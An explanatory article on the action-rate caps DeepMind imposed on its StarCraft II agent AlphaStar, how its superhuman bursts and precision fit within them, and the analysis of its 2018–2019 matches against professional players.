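# AlphaStar's limits on actions per minute and its bursts of superhuman unit control

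## StarCraft II, action rates and why DeepMind limited AlphaStar

AlphaStar is a computer program that plays StarCraft II, a strategy game from Blizzard Entertainment. DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory in London, built AlphaStar, and in December 2018 it won all ten of its games against two professional players. StarCraft II has no turns, so a player who gives orders faster gets more done. A computer can give orders far faster than a person, so DeepMind capped the total number of actions AlphaStar could take over periods of 5 to 60 seconds. Within those totals, AlphaStar acted slowly for much of a game and very quickly in fights, where it controlled its troops faster and more precisely than people do. After a dispute over whether the cap had made the contest fair, DeepMind adopted a stricter one in 2019.

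### How a game runs

Competitive StarCraft II matches are usually one against one. Each player picks one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and buildings. Oriol Vinyals, who led the AlphaStar project and had competed at the first StarCraft in his youth, compared the game to chess on the Lex Fridman Podcast in April 2019. The map is the board and the units are the pieces, but players start with almost no pieces and need resources to make more. A few workers gather minerals and gas, which the player uses for more workers, buildings, troops, or research that unlocks better troops. Workers bring in more income later, while troops give protection now or the chance to attack before the other side is ready.

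Each player sees only the parts of the map near their own units, so they scout by sending units out to look. Scouting takes a unit away from other work, and the opponent can also learn something from seeing it. A player loses when all their buildings are destroyed. A typical game lasts about ten minutes, and a long one can last up to an hour.

Players divide the work into macro, which is managing the economy, production and technology, and micro, which is controlling individual units, especially in combat. Time spent on one is taken from the other, because the game advances about 22 steps a second whether or not anyone gives an order. A factory that finishes a unit while its owner is busy elsewhere stands idle until the owner returns.

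Speed helps most visibly in fights. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, an analysis for the research group AI Impacts, notes that an outnumbered player can often come out ahead through better control. Suppose a dozen soldiers fight a dozen of the same kind. A player can keep a badly hurt soldier in the battle by pulling it back just before it dies, and can reduce the enemy's firepower sooner by aiming all fire at one soldier at a time. These orders are simple, but they are needed faster than a hand can give them. A human player also sees only the part of the map on the screen, so controlling the battle takes time away from managing the base.

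### Counting actions

Players measure speed in actions per minute (APM), the rate at which a player issues commands. No standard algorithm exists for calculating APM, according to Liquipedia's *Actions per Minute*, an article on the first StarCraft in a fan-written encyclopedia. One popular program for that game counts selecting a unit, ordering it to move and pressing a hotkey (a key that calls up a stored group of units), but not clicks on the small overview map.

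An APM figure depends as much on the length of time it is averaged over as on which commands are counted. Programs that analyse a recorded game average over the whole game, while counters that run during play mostly average over sixty seconds. A player who gives 50 commands in five seconds and then none for the next 55 has a rate of 600 APM over the five seconds but 50 APM over the minute. A burst is a stretch of seconds, like those first five, in which the rate is far above the longer-run average.

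According to Korzekwa, a very fast human can average well over 300 actions per minute (APM) for several minutes, with five-second bursts above 600. Reaching these rates takes skill, but many of the commands are easier than separate mouse clicks on chosen spots. Korzekwa examined ten seconds in which Serral, then one of the top players, reached 600 APM while tidying up his base after two battles. About a third of the hundred or so commands came from holding down one key for a fraction of a second, which told a row of Zerg larvae to turn into soldiers.

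Players also spam click, repeating commands that change nothing. Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, the stronger of AlphaStar's two professional opponents, reached some of his highest action rates early in a game, when there was little to do, by switching back and forth between his workers and his main building without giving either a new order. Korzekwa guessed that this might warm up the fingers, let a player watch two things at once, or just fill the time. On a slow connection, repeating an order can help because the second copy may get through if the first did not.

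Effective actions per minute (EPM) leaves out repeated or empty commands, but somebody still has to decide what counts as empty. One program for the first StarCraft excludes orders for units the player cannot yet afford, selections with no order after them, and repeated moves to the same spot. Liquipedia warns that such rules favour some styles of play. Constant small movements to keep flying units bunched together count in full, while repeated orders to a large ground army on a lagging connection may not. EPM also doesn't measure accuracy. Picking one wounded soldier out of a crowd adds one action to the total, the same as clicking on open ground, though it is much harder for a person and no harder for a program.

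### How AlphaStar learned, and what it could do in one action

AlphaStar is a neural network whose behaviour comes from millions of numerical settings adjusted during training, with no hand-written rules about when to attack or what to build. DeepMind trained it in two stages.

The network first learned to imitate people. Blizzard had released a large collection of anonymous replays, which are recordings of games between human players, and the network learned to predict each player's next action. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Vinyals explained why the project could hardly do without this step. The usual alternative, reinforcement learning, starts from random actions and strengthens whatever leads to a win. In StarCraft II the workers begin by mining on their own, and almost any random order early in the game takes them away from it. To found a second base, an agent (a program that acts) must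 send a worker to a sensible place, put up a building, wait for it to finish and then move more workers there. An agent clicking at random would practically never produce that sequence, so it could not learn from it.

The replays came from players with a Match Making Rating (MMR) of 3,000 or more. MMR is Blizzard's measure of player strength, similar to the Elo rating in chess, and the best players are rated near 7,000. The resulting agent won 95% of its games against "Elite", one of StarCraft II's built-in computer opponents, but was weaker than the people it had imitated. It also picked up their habits, including spam clicking.

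The second stage was reinforcement learning in what DeepMind called a league. Copies of the agent played one another, and training pushed each copy towards whatever won. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the blog post that announced the matches, describes keeping frozen versions of older agents in the pool so that new ones did not lose the ability to beat them. DeepMind also gave some agents specific goals, such as defeating a particular rival or building more of a certain unit, which kept the strategies varied. The league ran for 14 days, and an agent could go through up to 200 years of play in that time. The two professionals faced a different agent from this league in each of the ten games.

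*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes what makes up a single action in the later version of AlphaStar. Each action specifies what to do, from several hundred types such as moving or building; which units should do it; the location or target; and how long to wait before looking at the game again. There are about 10<sup>26</sup> possible combinations at each step.

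A person who wants three particular soldiers out of twenty to retreat must first select those three, then give the order. AlphaStar could specify the three soldiers and their destination in one command, which its own software counts as one agent action. One agent action can therefore replace several human actions, and Blizzard's counter records some agent actions more than once. Vinyals and colleagues call the conversion between the two counts "non-trivial".

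AlphaStar's action rate depends on how long it waits between looks at the game. In the 2019 version, the wait averaged 370 milliseconds, or roughly 160 looks per minute, but it could last several seconds. An agent that waited only one game step each time would issue more than 1,300 commands a minute, ignoring computing time. AlphaStar first learned its waiting times from the replays, so its timing was roughly human at the start. Reinforcement learning could then lengthen or shorten the waits wherever that helped it win.

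The December 2018 agents also used what DeepMind calls the raw interface, which gave them a list of all visible units across the map and let them issue commands by specifying units and coordinates. They did not have to move the screen around the map or aim a mouse.

### Why DeepMind wanted a limit

Programs that play StarCraft, which players call bots, had long been fast but had few other strengths. DeepMind wrote that most of them control each unit separately and sustain thousands or even tens of thousands of APM. In *Checking in with the DeepMind StarCraft II Team* (Groot, 2018), an interview for Blizzard, Vinyals recalled working as a doctoral student on the Overmind, a bot from the University of California, Berkeley. The Overmind won a competition among bots by using swarms of mutalisks, flying Zerg units that can shoot while they move. Hand-written rules decided what it built and when,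 but it had learned how to control the mutalisks.

The Overmind is also the best evidence against the need to cap bots' APM. Weber (2011), in *APM is not everything in StarCraft*, reported that it often exceeded 10,000 APM in battle and averaged 3,397 over a game, yet frequently lost to Weber's own bot, which averaged 207. Many of the Overmind's orders had no effect, and Weber thought that too many orders could even reduce the damage its units did. He concluded that a fair match between a bot and a human did not require an APM cap.

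The games don't fully support that conclusion. They show that thousands of careless orders can lose to two hundred sensible ones, but not how a bot that was both fast and sensible would do. There was no such bot to test in 2011. As late as 2019, Vinyals and colleagues wrote that no earlier StarCraft bot had beaten even a strong amateur.

DeepMind limited AlphaStar partly because Blizzard designed StarCraft II for people, whose reactions and hands are slow. Without those constraints it becomes a different game. Vinyals explained on the Lex Fridman Podcast that when a new and unexpectedly strong use of a unit spreads among players, Blizzard adjusts the rules to weaken the unit. The strength of every unit therefore reflects what human players have managed to do with it. A unit that is fair when people control it may be overwhelming when a program steers each copy separately, and a counter that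 works between people may fail. Vinyals and colleagues write that the fastest bots' abilities make them hard to compare with people and invalidate certain strategies.

DeepMind also limited AlphaStar to keep StarCraft II useful as a benchmark, a standard task for measuring progress. The company had chosen the game because it requires long-term planning and decisions based on incomplete information, and a program that won by speed alone would have shown little about either. Vinyals said that playing at very high APM might look cool but would not help DeepMind measure what its agents could do, and would make the benchmark useless. Asked in January 2019 whether the public would ever see AlphaStar without a cap, he replied that the team had no interest in StarCraft with unlimited APM.

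A limit on actions also creates what Vinyals and colleagues call an "action economy", in which an agent has to decide which actions matter most, much as it decides how to spend its minerals.

None of this determines what the limit should be, and the same authors concede that there is no accepted definition of fairness for real-time matches between people and computers. DeepMind asked Blizzard and professional players for advice and based its first limits on statistics of human play. These windowed limits capped the number of actions within a set period, from a rate of 600 APM over five seconds to 300 APM over a full minute. The 2019 version had a single cap of 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds.

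### Timeline

- **12 December 2018.** AlphaStar beats Dario "TLO" Wünsch 5–0 in private. TLO, a Zerg specialist, plays Protoss, the only race these agents know.
- **19 December 2018.** After another week of training, AlphaStar beats MaNa 5–0, again in private. MaNa is a Protoss specialist and among the ten strongest players of that race.
- **24 January 2019.** DeepMind reveals the results in a live broadcast and releases the replays. In an exhibition game that day MaNa defeats a new version, which has trained for only seven days and has to move a view over the map as people do. Newcomb (2019), in *Have Hope, Humanity*, gives the final tally as one human win in eleven games.
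- **July 2019.** On 10 July DeepMind and Blizzard announce that AlphaStar will play on the European ladder, Blizzard's online ranking system. It plays under anonymous accounts, against people who have agreed to take part.
- **30 October 2019.** *Nature* publishes the paper by Vinyals and colleagues. Under the stricter limit, AlphaStar has reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three races, and ranks above 99.8% of rated human players.

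## The limit of December 2018 and what it allowed

The agents that beat TLO and MaNa played under four simultaneous caps on actions per minute (APM): 600 over 5 seconds, 400 over 15, 320 over 30 and 300 over 60. DeepMind's software dropped any commands beyond these caps. Vinyals gave the figures the day after the January 2019 broadcast, when viewers asked why AlphaStar had looked so fast. DeepMind's post about the matches gave AlphaStar's average APM but did not mention the caps.

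The limit's values came from human statistics, but Vinyals did not say which players or commands these covered. The team had consulted Blizzard and TLO, who was also one of AlphaStar's two opponents. Vinyals said that they had asked only a few people and would take the viewers' criticism into account.

### The caps as numbers of actions

A rate per minute is easy to misread when it applies to a few seconds. Over the shortest period, 5 seconds, the limit of 600 actions per minute allowed an agent up to 50 actions (600 × 5 / 60).

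| Period | Cap as a rate | Cap as a count | Even share of 300 a minute | Cap divided by even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 600 APM | 50 | 25 | 2.0 |
| 15 seconds | 400 APM | 100 | 75 | 1.33 |
| 30 seconds | 320 APM | 160 | 150 | 1.07 |
| 60 seconds | 300 APM | 300 | 300 | 1.0 |

The even share is the number of actions an agent would use in each period if it spread its 300 actions uniformly over the minute. The caps allow hardly any more than that over half a minute, but twice as much over five seconds.

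The caps ruled out the kind of play earlier bots were notorious for. The 60-second cap alone would have blocked about nine in ten of the Overmind's commands, given its average of 3,397 APM. An agent under these caps could be very fast only in short bursts, but a short burst can be enough to decide a fight in StarCraft II.

### A fight that takes a third of the minute

Suppose an agent has one ten-second fight every minute and saves as many actions for it as the caps permit. The 5-second cap allows 50 actions in each half of the fight, or 100 in all. The schedule below gives the fight these actions and still uses the full 300 allowed in the minute.

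| Seconds | What the agent does | Actions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | Fights | 100 | 600 APM |
| 10–15 | Waits | 0 | 0 |
| 15–30 | Manages its base | 60 | 240 APM |
| 30–40 | Manages its base, faster | 80 | 480 APM |
| 40–55 | Manages its base | 60 | 240 APM |
| 55–60 | Waits | 0 | 0 |

The 15-second cap makes the two waits necessary. The fight uses all 100 actions allowed in any 15 seconds, so the agent has to stay idle for the five seconds before it and the five seconds after. The 30-second cap leaves 60 actions for the rest of the half minute that begins with the fight. Later half minutes also stay within the cap. The one from second 15 to second 45, for instance, contains 60 + 80 + 20 = 160 actions, exactly the maximum. Because the minute ends with a wait, the agent can repeat the pattern every minute without exceeding any cap.

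If the minute's 300 actions were spread evenly, a ten-second fight would get 50. This schedule gives it 100 and leaves the agent 200 for the other 50 seconds. That is an average of 240 APM, only a fifth less than an even spread would allow.

The advantage shrinks in longer fights. An agent can take the same 100 actions in a 15-second fight as in a 10-second one, and in a 30-second fight it can take 160, only ten more than an even share of the one-minute limit. An agent under these caps therefore does best when it can finish a fight within about ten seconds, or break it off and come back.

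### What could happen inside five seconds

The schedule assumes that the agent spaces its commands evenly within each row of the table, but the caps did not require this. The shortest period they covered was five seconds, so an agent could space its 50 commands in any way within that period.

The game advances in steps, which limits how closely an agent can space its commands. *StarCraft II* (Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced DeepMind's research software for the game, gives 16 steps a second at normal speed and 22.4 at the faster speed. Ranked matches use a setting that Liquipedia's *Game Speed* lists as 1.4 times normal, which is also 22.4 steps a second. If an agent gives one command at every step, 50 commands take 50 / 22.4 seconds, or about 2.2 seconds, at a rate of 22.4 × 60, or about 1,340 APM. It then has to stop for the remaining 2.8 seconds, and its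 average over the five seconds is 600 APM, which is within the cap.

This calculation rests on three assumptions.

AlphaStar could give a command at every step, but no more than one. The agents chose how many steps to wait between commands. A step lasts 45 milliseconds, according to *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023), a paper on later DeepMind agents built on the same design. With the shortest wait, an agent could therefore give one command every 45 milliseconds.

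The calculation also assumes that the caps are measured in real seconds, which is the natural reading. However, DeepMind's software for the game often counts 16 steps as a second, whatever the speed of play. If the caps did the same, a "five-second" period would be 80 steps long and last only 3.6 real seconds, and all four caps would be 40% looser than they appear.

The last assumption, that AlphaStar's hardware could keep up, is doubtful. David Silver, who led the project with Vinyals, said that the network needed about 50 milliseconds to compute an action, slightly longer than a step. If it computed actions one after another, it could give at most 20 commands a second, or 1,200 APM, and 50 commands would take 2.5 seconds. Passing information between the game and the program took about another 50 milliseconds. If AlphaStar had to finish both before it looked at the game again, it could give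 only ten commands a second. At that rate, 600 APM, the 5-second cap would never have dropped a command. Vinyals said that the game did not pause for AlphaStar's answers, but he did not say whether the program could start on one action while the previous one was still on its way. The cap permitted at most 1,340 APM at one command per step, but the true maximum in the matches may have been lower.

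One viewer noticed this gap at the time but overstated it. He suggested that AlphaStar could average 500 actions by taking 2,500 in one second and none in the next four. That would be an average of 500 actions per second, or 30,000 APM, which is fifty times what the cap allowed. Another viewer corrected the figure to 50 actions in one second. This satisfies the cap, but at one command per step AlphaStar could issue only 22 commands in a second.

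DeepMind's earlier limit did not let agents save up actions for a burst. In its 2017 experiments, agents acted once every eight steps, which allowed 14 actions in any five seconds. Vinyals and colleagues put this rate at about 180 APM and thought it reasonable for an intermediate player. At least one viewer of the broadcast believed that AlphaStar was still under this limit, and asked why its rate went so far above 180 APM for long periods.

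### Sliding and resetting windows

"At most 50 actions in five seconds" can mean two rules. Under a sliding window, each time the agent gives a command, the software counts the actions in the previous five seconds and drops the command if there are already 50. Under a resetting window, the software divides the game into fixed five-second blocks and resets the count to zero at the start of each block.

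To put it more exactly, let N(t, t + w) be the number of actions in the w seconds after time t, and let c be the cap. A sliding window requires

N(t, t + w) ≤ c for every time t.

A resetting window requires this only when t is 0, w, 2w, 3w and so on.

The resetting rule is looser than a sliding window because an agent can concentrate its commands around the boundary between two blocks. It can give 50 commands in the last 2.2 seconds of one block and 50 more in the first 2.2 seconds of the next. It then sustains 1,340 APM for about 4.5 seconds, giving 100 commands without exceeding the limit of 50 per block. Under a sliding window, the second 50 could not begin until five seconds after the first 50 began.

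With resetting windows, an agent in the ten-second fight could use 50 actions at the end of one five-second block, 50 during the next, and 50 at the start of the one after. All four caps would permit this if the fight ran from about second 22.7 to second 32.3, because the 15-second and 30-second counts would both restart at second 30. The agent would then have 150 actions, half of the minute's total and three times the even share. With sliding windows the maximum is 100, since any ten seconds consist of two five-second stretches with at most 50 actions each.

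When the count resets with each block, a stretch as long as the window can overlap at most two blocks, so it can contain at most 2c actions. The 15-second cap, stated as 400 APM, therefore allows up to 200 actions in 15 seconds, or 800 APM.

To exploit the resets deliberately, an agent would need information about when they occurred. According to Vinyals and colleagues, the 2019 agents received the current game time as an input, so training could in principle have taught them to time their fights to the resets. There is no evidence that any version of AlphaStar did so.

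No source specifies which rule DeepMind used. Vinyals used the phrase "5 second periods" in January 2019, and the paper published that October has "five second window", but both phrases fit either rule. It is also unclear whether dropped commands counted towards the total. Under a sliding window, if they did, an agent that kept giving commands after reaching the cap would keep itself blocked. If they did not, it would lose only the excess commands and could act again as soon as its older ones passed out of the window.

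The schedule in the table above works under both rules, so the doubled share for a ten-second fight does not depend on the answer.

### Why the screen showed more than 1,000 APM

Viewers of the broadcast saw AlphaStar's APM pass 1,000 during battles. This looked like a clear violation of the cap of 600 APM over five seconds, and one viewer sent Vinyals a link to the moment and asked what the cap applied to. He replied that DeepMind was capping APM, and that the game's counter multiplied some actions.

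The cap applied to agent actions, the commands that pass through PySC2, DeepMind's software for connecting programs to StarCraft II. Blizzard's counter gives different commands different weights:

| Command | Counts as |
|---|---|
| Order with a target, such as move, attack or place a building | 2 |
| Order without a target, such as stop or train a unit | 1 |
| Right-click | 1 |
| Selecting units, or using a stored group | 1 |
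| Anything else, including moving the view | 0 |

The "current" APM that the game displays is an average over the last five seconds, the same length as DeepMind's shortest period. If an agent used its 50 actions on moves and attacks with targets, Blizzard's counter would record 100, and the display would show 1,200 APM. The display would exceed 1,000 if at least 34 of the 50 had targets, which can easily happen in a battle, where most orders send a unit somewhere or point it at an enemy. A display of more than 1,000 is therefore consistent with the cap.

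The speed of the game's clock does not explain the high figures. According to Liquipedia, older versions of StarCraft II calculated APM in normal-speed time, even when the game ran faster. One displayed minute then lasted only about 43 real seconds, so a player who gave 300 commands in a real minute had a displayed rate of about 214. The display has used real time since the expansion Legacy of the Void, the version AlphaStar played. Human figures from earlier years are therefore too low by the same factor when compared with AlphaStar's.

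The difference between the two counts also favoured AlphaStar in a way the display did not show. When a person selects a soldier and sends it to a spot, Blizzard's counter records three actions, one for the selection and two for the order. AlphaStar did both in a single command, which counted as one action under DeepMind's cap. For orders of this kind, 600 agent actions a minute correspond to 1,800 on Blizzard's counter, which players use to measure their own speed. The ratio is smaller for other orders. For example, when a person right-clicks on the ground with a group already selected, Blizzard's counter records that one command as one action.

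An action in DeepMind's own software had also come to include more. In the 2017 version, Vinyals and colleagues had combined the key press and mouse click of a move order into one action, but an agent still had to select its units beforehand with a separate action. The raw interface of December 2018 removed that step. The later agents that Mathieu and colleagues describe can give an order to up to 64 units with a single action.

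DeepMind's published numbers give no consistent way to convert between the two counts. The company said AlphaStar averaged about 280 APM in the matches. Silver said the agents looked at the game every 250 milliseconds on average, which allows 240 commands a minute if they issued one per look. Vinyals said a game without camera movements took about 1,000 moves and the average game lasted ten minutes, which works out to 100 moves a minute. These three figures cannot all describe the same quantity. If the last is about right for agent actions, AlphaStar typically used only a third of the actions the 60-second cap allowed, which left plenty for any fight.

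### Why human peaks make a loose cap

People normally play at 30 to 300 APM, according to Vinyals and colleagues (2017), and professionals often spike above 500. The December 2018 caps of 300 APM over a full minute and 600 over five seconds are near the top of those ranges. They look like limits a fast professional would just about reach, but this comparison ignores what professionals are doing when they play at such rates.

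To look into this, Korzekwa asked StarCraft players online who the fastest professionals were, then used 15 recordings of tournament games those professionals had played against other humans. In each game he took the players' highest five-second APM peaks, noted whether they were fighting at the time, and added some five-second stretches that were mostly combat. Peaks of 550 to 600 APM were common outside combat, while most peaks in combat fell between 200 and 350, with a few much higher.

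The few high rates were hard to interpret because Korzekwa could not separate army orders from orders to train units or from repeated clicks in any of the fastest combat peaks. Leaving such commands aside, he was not confident that anyone had exceeded 400 to 450 APM in combat. His sample was small and he sorted the commands by eye, so the exact numbers are uncertain. But a combat rate of 200 to 350 APM is 17 to 29 actions in five seconds, and AlphaStar was allowed 50, so the gap would remain even with a fair amount of error.

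Human figures from 2019 show that raw APM peaks can be misleading. Vinyals and colleagues recorded the APM of people on Blizzard's ladder and of the later AlphaStar. The highest human value was 890 for Terran, 1,814 for Protoss and 4,199 for Zerg. The Zerg peak is about 70 actions a second, and nobody makes 70 separate decisions in a second. Players can reach such numbers by holding down keys, and some, including TLO, set up their keyboards for rapid repetition.

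A cap based on these peaks restricts a person and a program very differently. When a person reaches 600 APM, many of the commands are empty, repeated or very easy, and the person could not replace them with 50 precise orders to individual soldiers, as a program can. Because DeepMind capped APM and not EPM, an empty command used up as much of AlphaStar's allowance as a useful one. But AlphaStar did not have to give any empty commands, so all 50 of its actions could be useful.

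The mismatch may be even larger if DeepMind took the human statistics from Blizzard's counter, which counted every targeted order twice and every selection once. Applying the same numbers to agent actions would then have made the cap up to three times as loose for the orders that matter most in a fight. Vinyals did not say how the team had counted the human actions, so this is only a possibility.

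One argument for using peaks comes from a former semi-professional player, who replied to Korzekwa that MaNa shows how fast human hands can go when he switches rapidly between two groups of units. In this view, people have the physical speed to control soldiers one by one, but they need time to work out which order to give. A limit meant to offset a computer's advantage over human hands should therefore match how fast hands can move. If the program still wins because it finds good orders sooner, it wins by thinking faster, which is also how professionals beat amateurs.

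This argument's weak point is that hand speed depends on the task, and pressing the same two keys in turn requires no aim. Another reader similarly objected that in a real fight, seeing which unit is in danger and moving the hand to it are parts of one process, so a test of pure clicking speed measures something that never occurs in a game. He thought DeepMind didn't need to find the exact human level, because it could set the cap a little below any plausible estimate, and a win would then be hard to attribute to speed.

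Korzekwa suggested a more definite standard, the lowest speed at which people still win at the top level. Among the winners in his sample, the lowest combat peak was 215 APM, or about 18 actions in five seconds. DeepMind's 2019 limit of 22 agent actions in five seconds was much closer to that figure than to the December 2018 limit of 50.

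## The games against MaNa: where the actions were spent

The fourth of AlphaStar's five games against MaNa drew the most criticism. AlphaStar had an army of Stalkers and MaNa had an army of Immortals, which normally beat Stalkers. AlphaStar split its army into three groups, attacked with all three at once and won the game by destroying every Immortal. MaNa later attributed AlphaStar's wins to mechanics, meaning how well it controlled its units. The replays partly support this, because AlphaStar fought faster in all five games than professionals appear to.

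### Stalkers, Immortals and Blink

All five games were Protoss against Protoss on the same map, Catalyst LE, so both sides had the same units to choose from. The Stalker is one of the first fighting units a Protoss player can build. It walks on the ground and can shoot both ground and air targets from a distance. The player can later research Blink, which lets each Stalker jump a short distance instantly. The Stalker must then wait several seconds before jumping again.

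The Immortal is slower and heavier, and does extra damage to armoured units such as Stalkers. Alex Irpan, who works on machine learning and used to follow professional StarCraft, wrote in February 2019 that Stalkers had always been a core Protoss unit but that Immortals eventually counter, or reliably beat, them. A later DeepMind post (2019) used Stalkers, Immortals and a flying unit, the Void Ray, to illustrate how units beat one another as in rock-paper-scissors. One viewer of the January broadcast thought that four to six Immortals could kill a Stalker almost at once, and that without Blink no amount of control would save it.

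Players usually switch to other units when an opponent builds a counter to the ones they have. AlphaStar kept making Stalkers, at times "in pure defiance of common sense", as Irpan put it. He named game 4 as the clearest case. AlphaStar made hit-and-run attacks on MaNa's army with three groups of Stalkers that were too far apart to fit on one screen. If the Immortals turned on one group, that group could jump away while the others kept firing. This wore the Immortals down until AlphaStar could finish them off.

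*AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), a report on the website of MaNa's team, Team Liquid, compared AlphaStar's flanking moves and precise use of Blink to those of bots with extremely high APM. One reader there guessed from the replays that good control made AlphaStar's army as effective as one 10 to 20% larger.

### What pulling back a damaged unit does

A unit in StarCraft II deals the same damage at low health as at full health. Damage therefore doesn't reduce an army's firepower until a unit dies, and a player who spreads the damage across several units can keep them all shooting for longer.

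A simplified fight with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Armies A and B each have five identical units, each with 10 points of health. Once a second, every unit in the fight fires a shot that takes off one point. Each army aims all its shots at one target, and any shots left over when the target dies hit the next one. If no unit retreats, the armies shrink at the same pace and wipe each other out.

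Now suppose that A pulls back whichever unit B has just hit. That unit misses one round of shots and then rejoins the fight behind the others, while A keeps its healthiest unit in front, where B shoots at it. In the first second, B takes 5 points off one of A's units. Another five shots would kill that unit, but A has pulled it back, so the next five shots hit a fresh unit instead. But A then always has one unit out of action, so it fires four shots a second instead of five.

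| Time | Damage A has taken | A's units alive | Damage B has taken | B's units alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 seconds | 15 | 5 | 13 | 4 |
| 5 seconds | 23 | 5 | 21 | 3 |
| 8 seconds | 32 | 5 | 33 | 2 |
| 10 seconds | 36 | 5 | 41 | 1 |
| 13 seconds | 39 | 5 | 50 | 0 |

After five seconds A has taken more damage than B, but it still has all five units and B has only three. B's fire weakens further with each unit it loses. A fight that would have been a draw ends with B's army destroyed and all five of A's units alive.

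Blink makes the retreat much more reliable because it takes a Stalker out of range immediately, whereas a Stalker that walks away may still be in range for the next round of shots. Protoss units have shields that recharge after several seconds without being hit, so a Stalker that escapes recovers part of its health. The Immortals' shields recharge too, but only if the attackers leave them alone for long enough.

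The real fight was harder than this example because Immortals kill Stalkers in far fewer shots. If enough Immortals fire at one Stalker together, it dies before anyone can pull it back. Attacking from several directions may have helped, because a whole army can't as easily fire at the same target when its enemies are spread out.

Controlling army A takes about two orders a second (120 APM), one to pull a unit back and one to return another to the fight. Three such groups would take 360 APM, or 30 agent actions in five seconds, which is below DeepMind's five-second cap of 50. A person has to select each unit first, so they would need at least twice as many inputs, and they would also have to keep moving the view between the three groups.

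### The deciding fight in game 2

Game 2 had no such upset, but Korzekwa examined its commands in detail. MaNa was faster than AlphaStar both on average over the whole game (270 APM to 180) and in their fastest five seconds (615 to 495). DeepMind's averages for the matches are higher for both players, but the ratio is about the same.

The two peaks consisted of very different commands. MaNa reached his early in the game, while idly switching between his workers and main building. AlphaStar reached its peak near the end, in the fight that probably won it the game.

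In that fight, AlphaStar moved its units into MaNa's base, keeping them close together and out of vulnerable positions. It targeted the weakest defenders first and disabled others with an ability that lifts them off the ground. Once most of MaNa's troops were dead, it sent units to attack his workers. It used only a few commands in those seconds on its own base, to keep production going.

A rate of 495 APM is about 41 commands in five seconds. At its average rate for the game, AlphaStar would have given 15 in that time. Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar seemed to save a substantial part of its allowance for moments like this one.

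He also tested how empty commands affected his own APM. In one game against the built-in computer opponent, he added as many needless clicks and key presses as he could and averaged 130 APM. In another game that day, he played normally and averaged 50. The two games went about equally well. The test was very small, he calls himself a poor player, and he made little effort to keep up the extra clicking in fights. Still, it shows that a person can easily more than double their APM without playing any better.

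### Bursts in all five games

Korzekwa examined about ten five-second peaks from each of MaNa's five December games and compared them with his 15 tournament replays of fast professionals.

| Five-second rate in combat | APM | Commands in five seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest peak of a winning professional | 215 | 18 |
| Most peaks of professionals | 200–350 | 17–29 |
| Highest rate Korzekwa thought a professional might have reached | 400–450 | 33–38 |
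| AlphaStar's lowest peak in a win over MaNa | just under 500 | about 41 |

He found 14 cases in which AlphaStar averaged more than 400 APM over five seconds of combat. Six times it stayed above 500 for longer than five seconds. In these bursts he saw no spam clicking and none of the switching between groups that inflated MaNa's peak. However, Vinyals said the agents often repeated move orders, so some of AlphaStar's commands may have been redundant too.

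The lowest peak in the table presumably comes from game 2. Korzekwa calls it the smallest rate AlphaStar "needed" to win a game, but the replays record only how fast AlphaStar was, and it might have won some of these fights at a lower speed.

His comparison has several weaknesses, most of which he lists himself. He chose the professionals on the advice of a few Reddit users and some friends, who may have overlooked faster players. He started with 51 replay files. Some were too old to open, and he skipped others because they repeated a player, a map or a pairing of races. He stopped at 15 when he thought he had enough.

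Korzekwa, who is not an expert on the game, also judged by eye whether a player was mainly fighting. He may have missed some fighting, including a higher peak by the winner whose best combat rate he put at 215.

The graphs came from Scelight, a program for analysing replays, which seemed to record the times of some events wrongly by a few seconds. Such errors could matter a good deal because each measurement covers only five seconds. Scelight also leaves out certain actions, such as moving the view, and Korzekwa had not checked its code for other omissions.

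He chose five-second bins because other players were using them, and admits that the length is somewhat arbitrary. Bins this long can hide short bursts. If AlphaStar gave 50 commands in 2.2 seconds and the burst fell evenly across two bins, the graph would show 300 APM in each. Averaging can also hide a person's peak, but it hides more when the burst is faster and shorter.

These weaknesses do not obviously favour one side. Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar's speed advantage was large enough to have substantially influenced the match. He thought AlphaStar had probably won through speed, but that this was harder to show than many critics believed.

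Korzekwa's figures can't be compared with the APM that viewers saw on screen, which reached about 1,500 in game 4. The double counting of targeted orders explains a display of at most 1,200. The rest could have come from selections, if Blizzard's counter added one for each order, or from a cap that reset every five seconds. Neither DeepMind nor Blizzard has said which explanation, if either, is right.

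### Precision

Critics of the matches objected to AlphaStar's superhuman precision as well as its speed, according to Scientific American. A limit on the number of actions does not reduce the advantage of precision. If two players each give 20 commands in five seconds, but one selects the wrong unit five times, only 15 of that player's commands do what the player wanted.

People often make such mistakes in a crowded fight because they select units by clicking on them or dragging a box around them, and a dozen Stalkers close together overlap on the screen. AlphaStar specified units by their identifiers, so it could not click on the wrong one. One viewer was sure that MaNa could make ten groups of Stalkers jump as quickly as AlphaStar did, but thought MaNa could never select those groups so exactly from a large clump.

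AlphaStar also received every visible unit's health as a number. Irpan thought this probably made it easier to aim at one enemy at a time without overkill, which is wasting shots on a target already about to die. If three more shots will kill an enemy and five Stalkers are ready to fire, three should shoot at it and the other two should pick another target. A person would have to judge the enemy's health from a small bar and divide up the Stalkers by hand within a fraction of a second.

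Exact position data helped AlphaStar in the same way. The commentators noticed that it readily attacked up ramps and through narrow passages, where an army can easily get trapped. A viewer suggested that it could take this risk because it had the exact distance to the enemy.

Better control helped even in small fights, which need few commands. Synced's *GG! DeepMind Struts Its StarCraft Strength; Humans Strike Back* (2019) describes a game in which the two sides had almost equal resources and AlphaStar's three Stalkers forced back MaNa's three. During the fight, the commentator Dan "Artosis" Stemkoski said that whoever had the better control would come out ahead.

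In *Did AlphaStar just click faster*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that precision mattered much more than speed. He considered the fight at over 1,200 APM unusual, and thought that in most fights, with six to ten units, AlphaStar acted about as fast as its opponent. He wrote that its clicks were simply better for "98% of the game".

He did not say how he got 98%, but Korzekwa's count gives a similar figure. If the five games lasted about ten minutes each, they contained about 600 five-second stretches. AlphaStar exceeded 400 APM in combat in at least 14 of these, a little over 2%.

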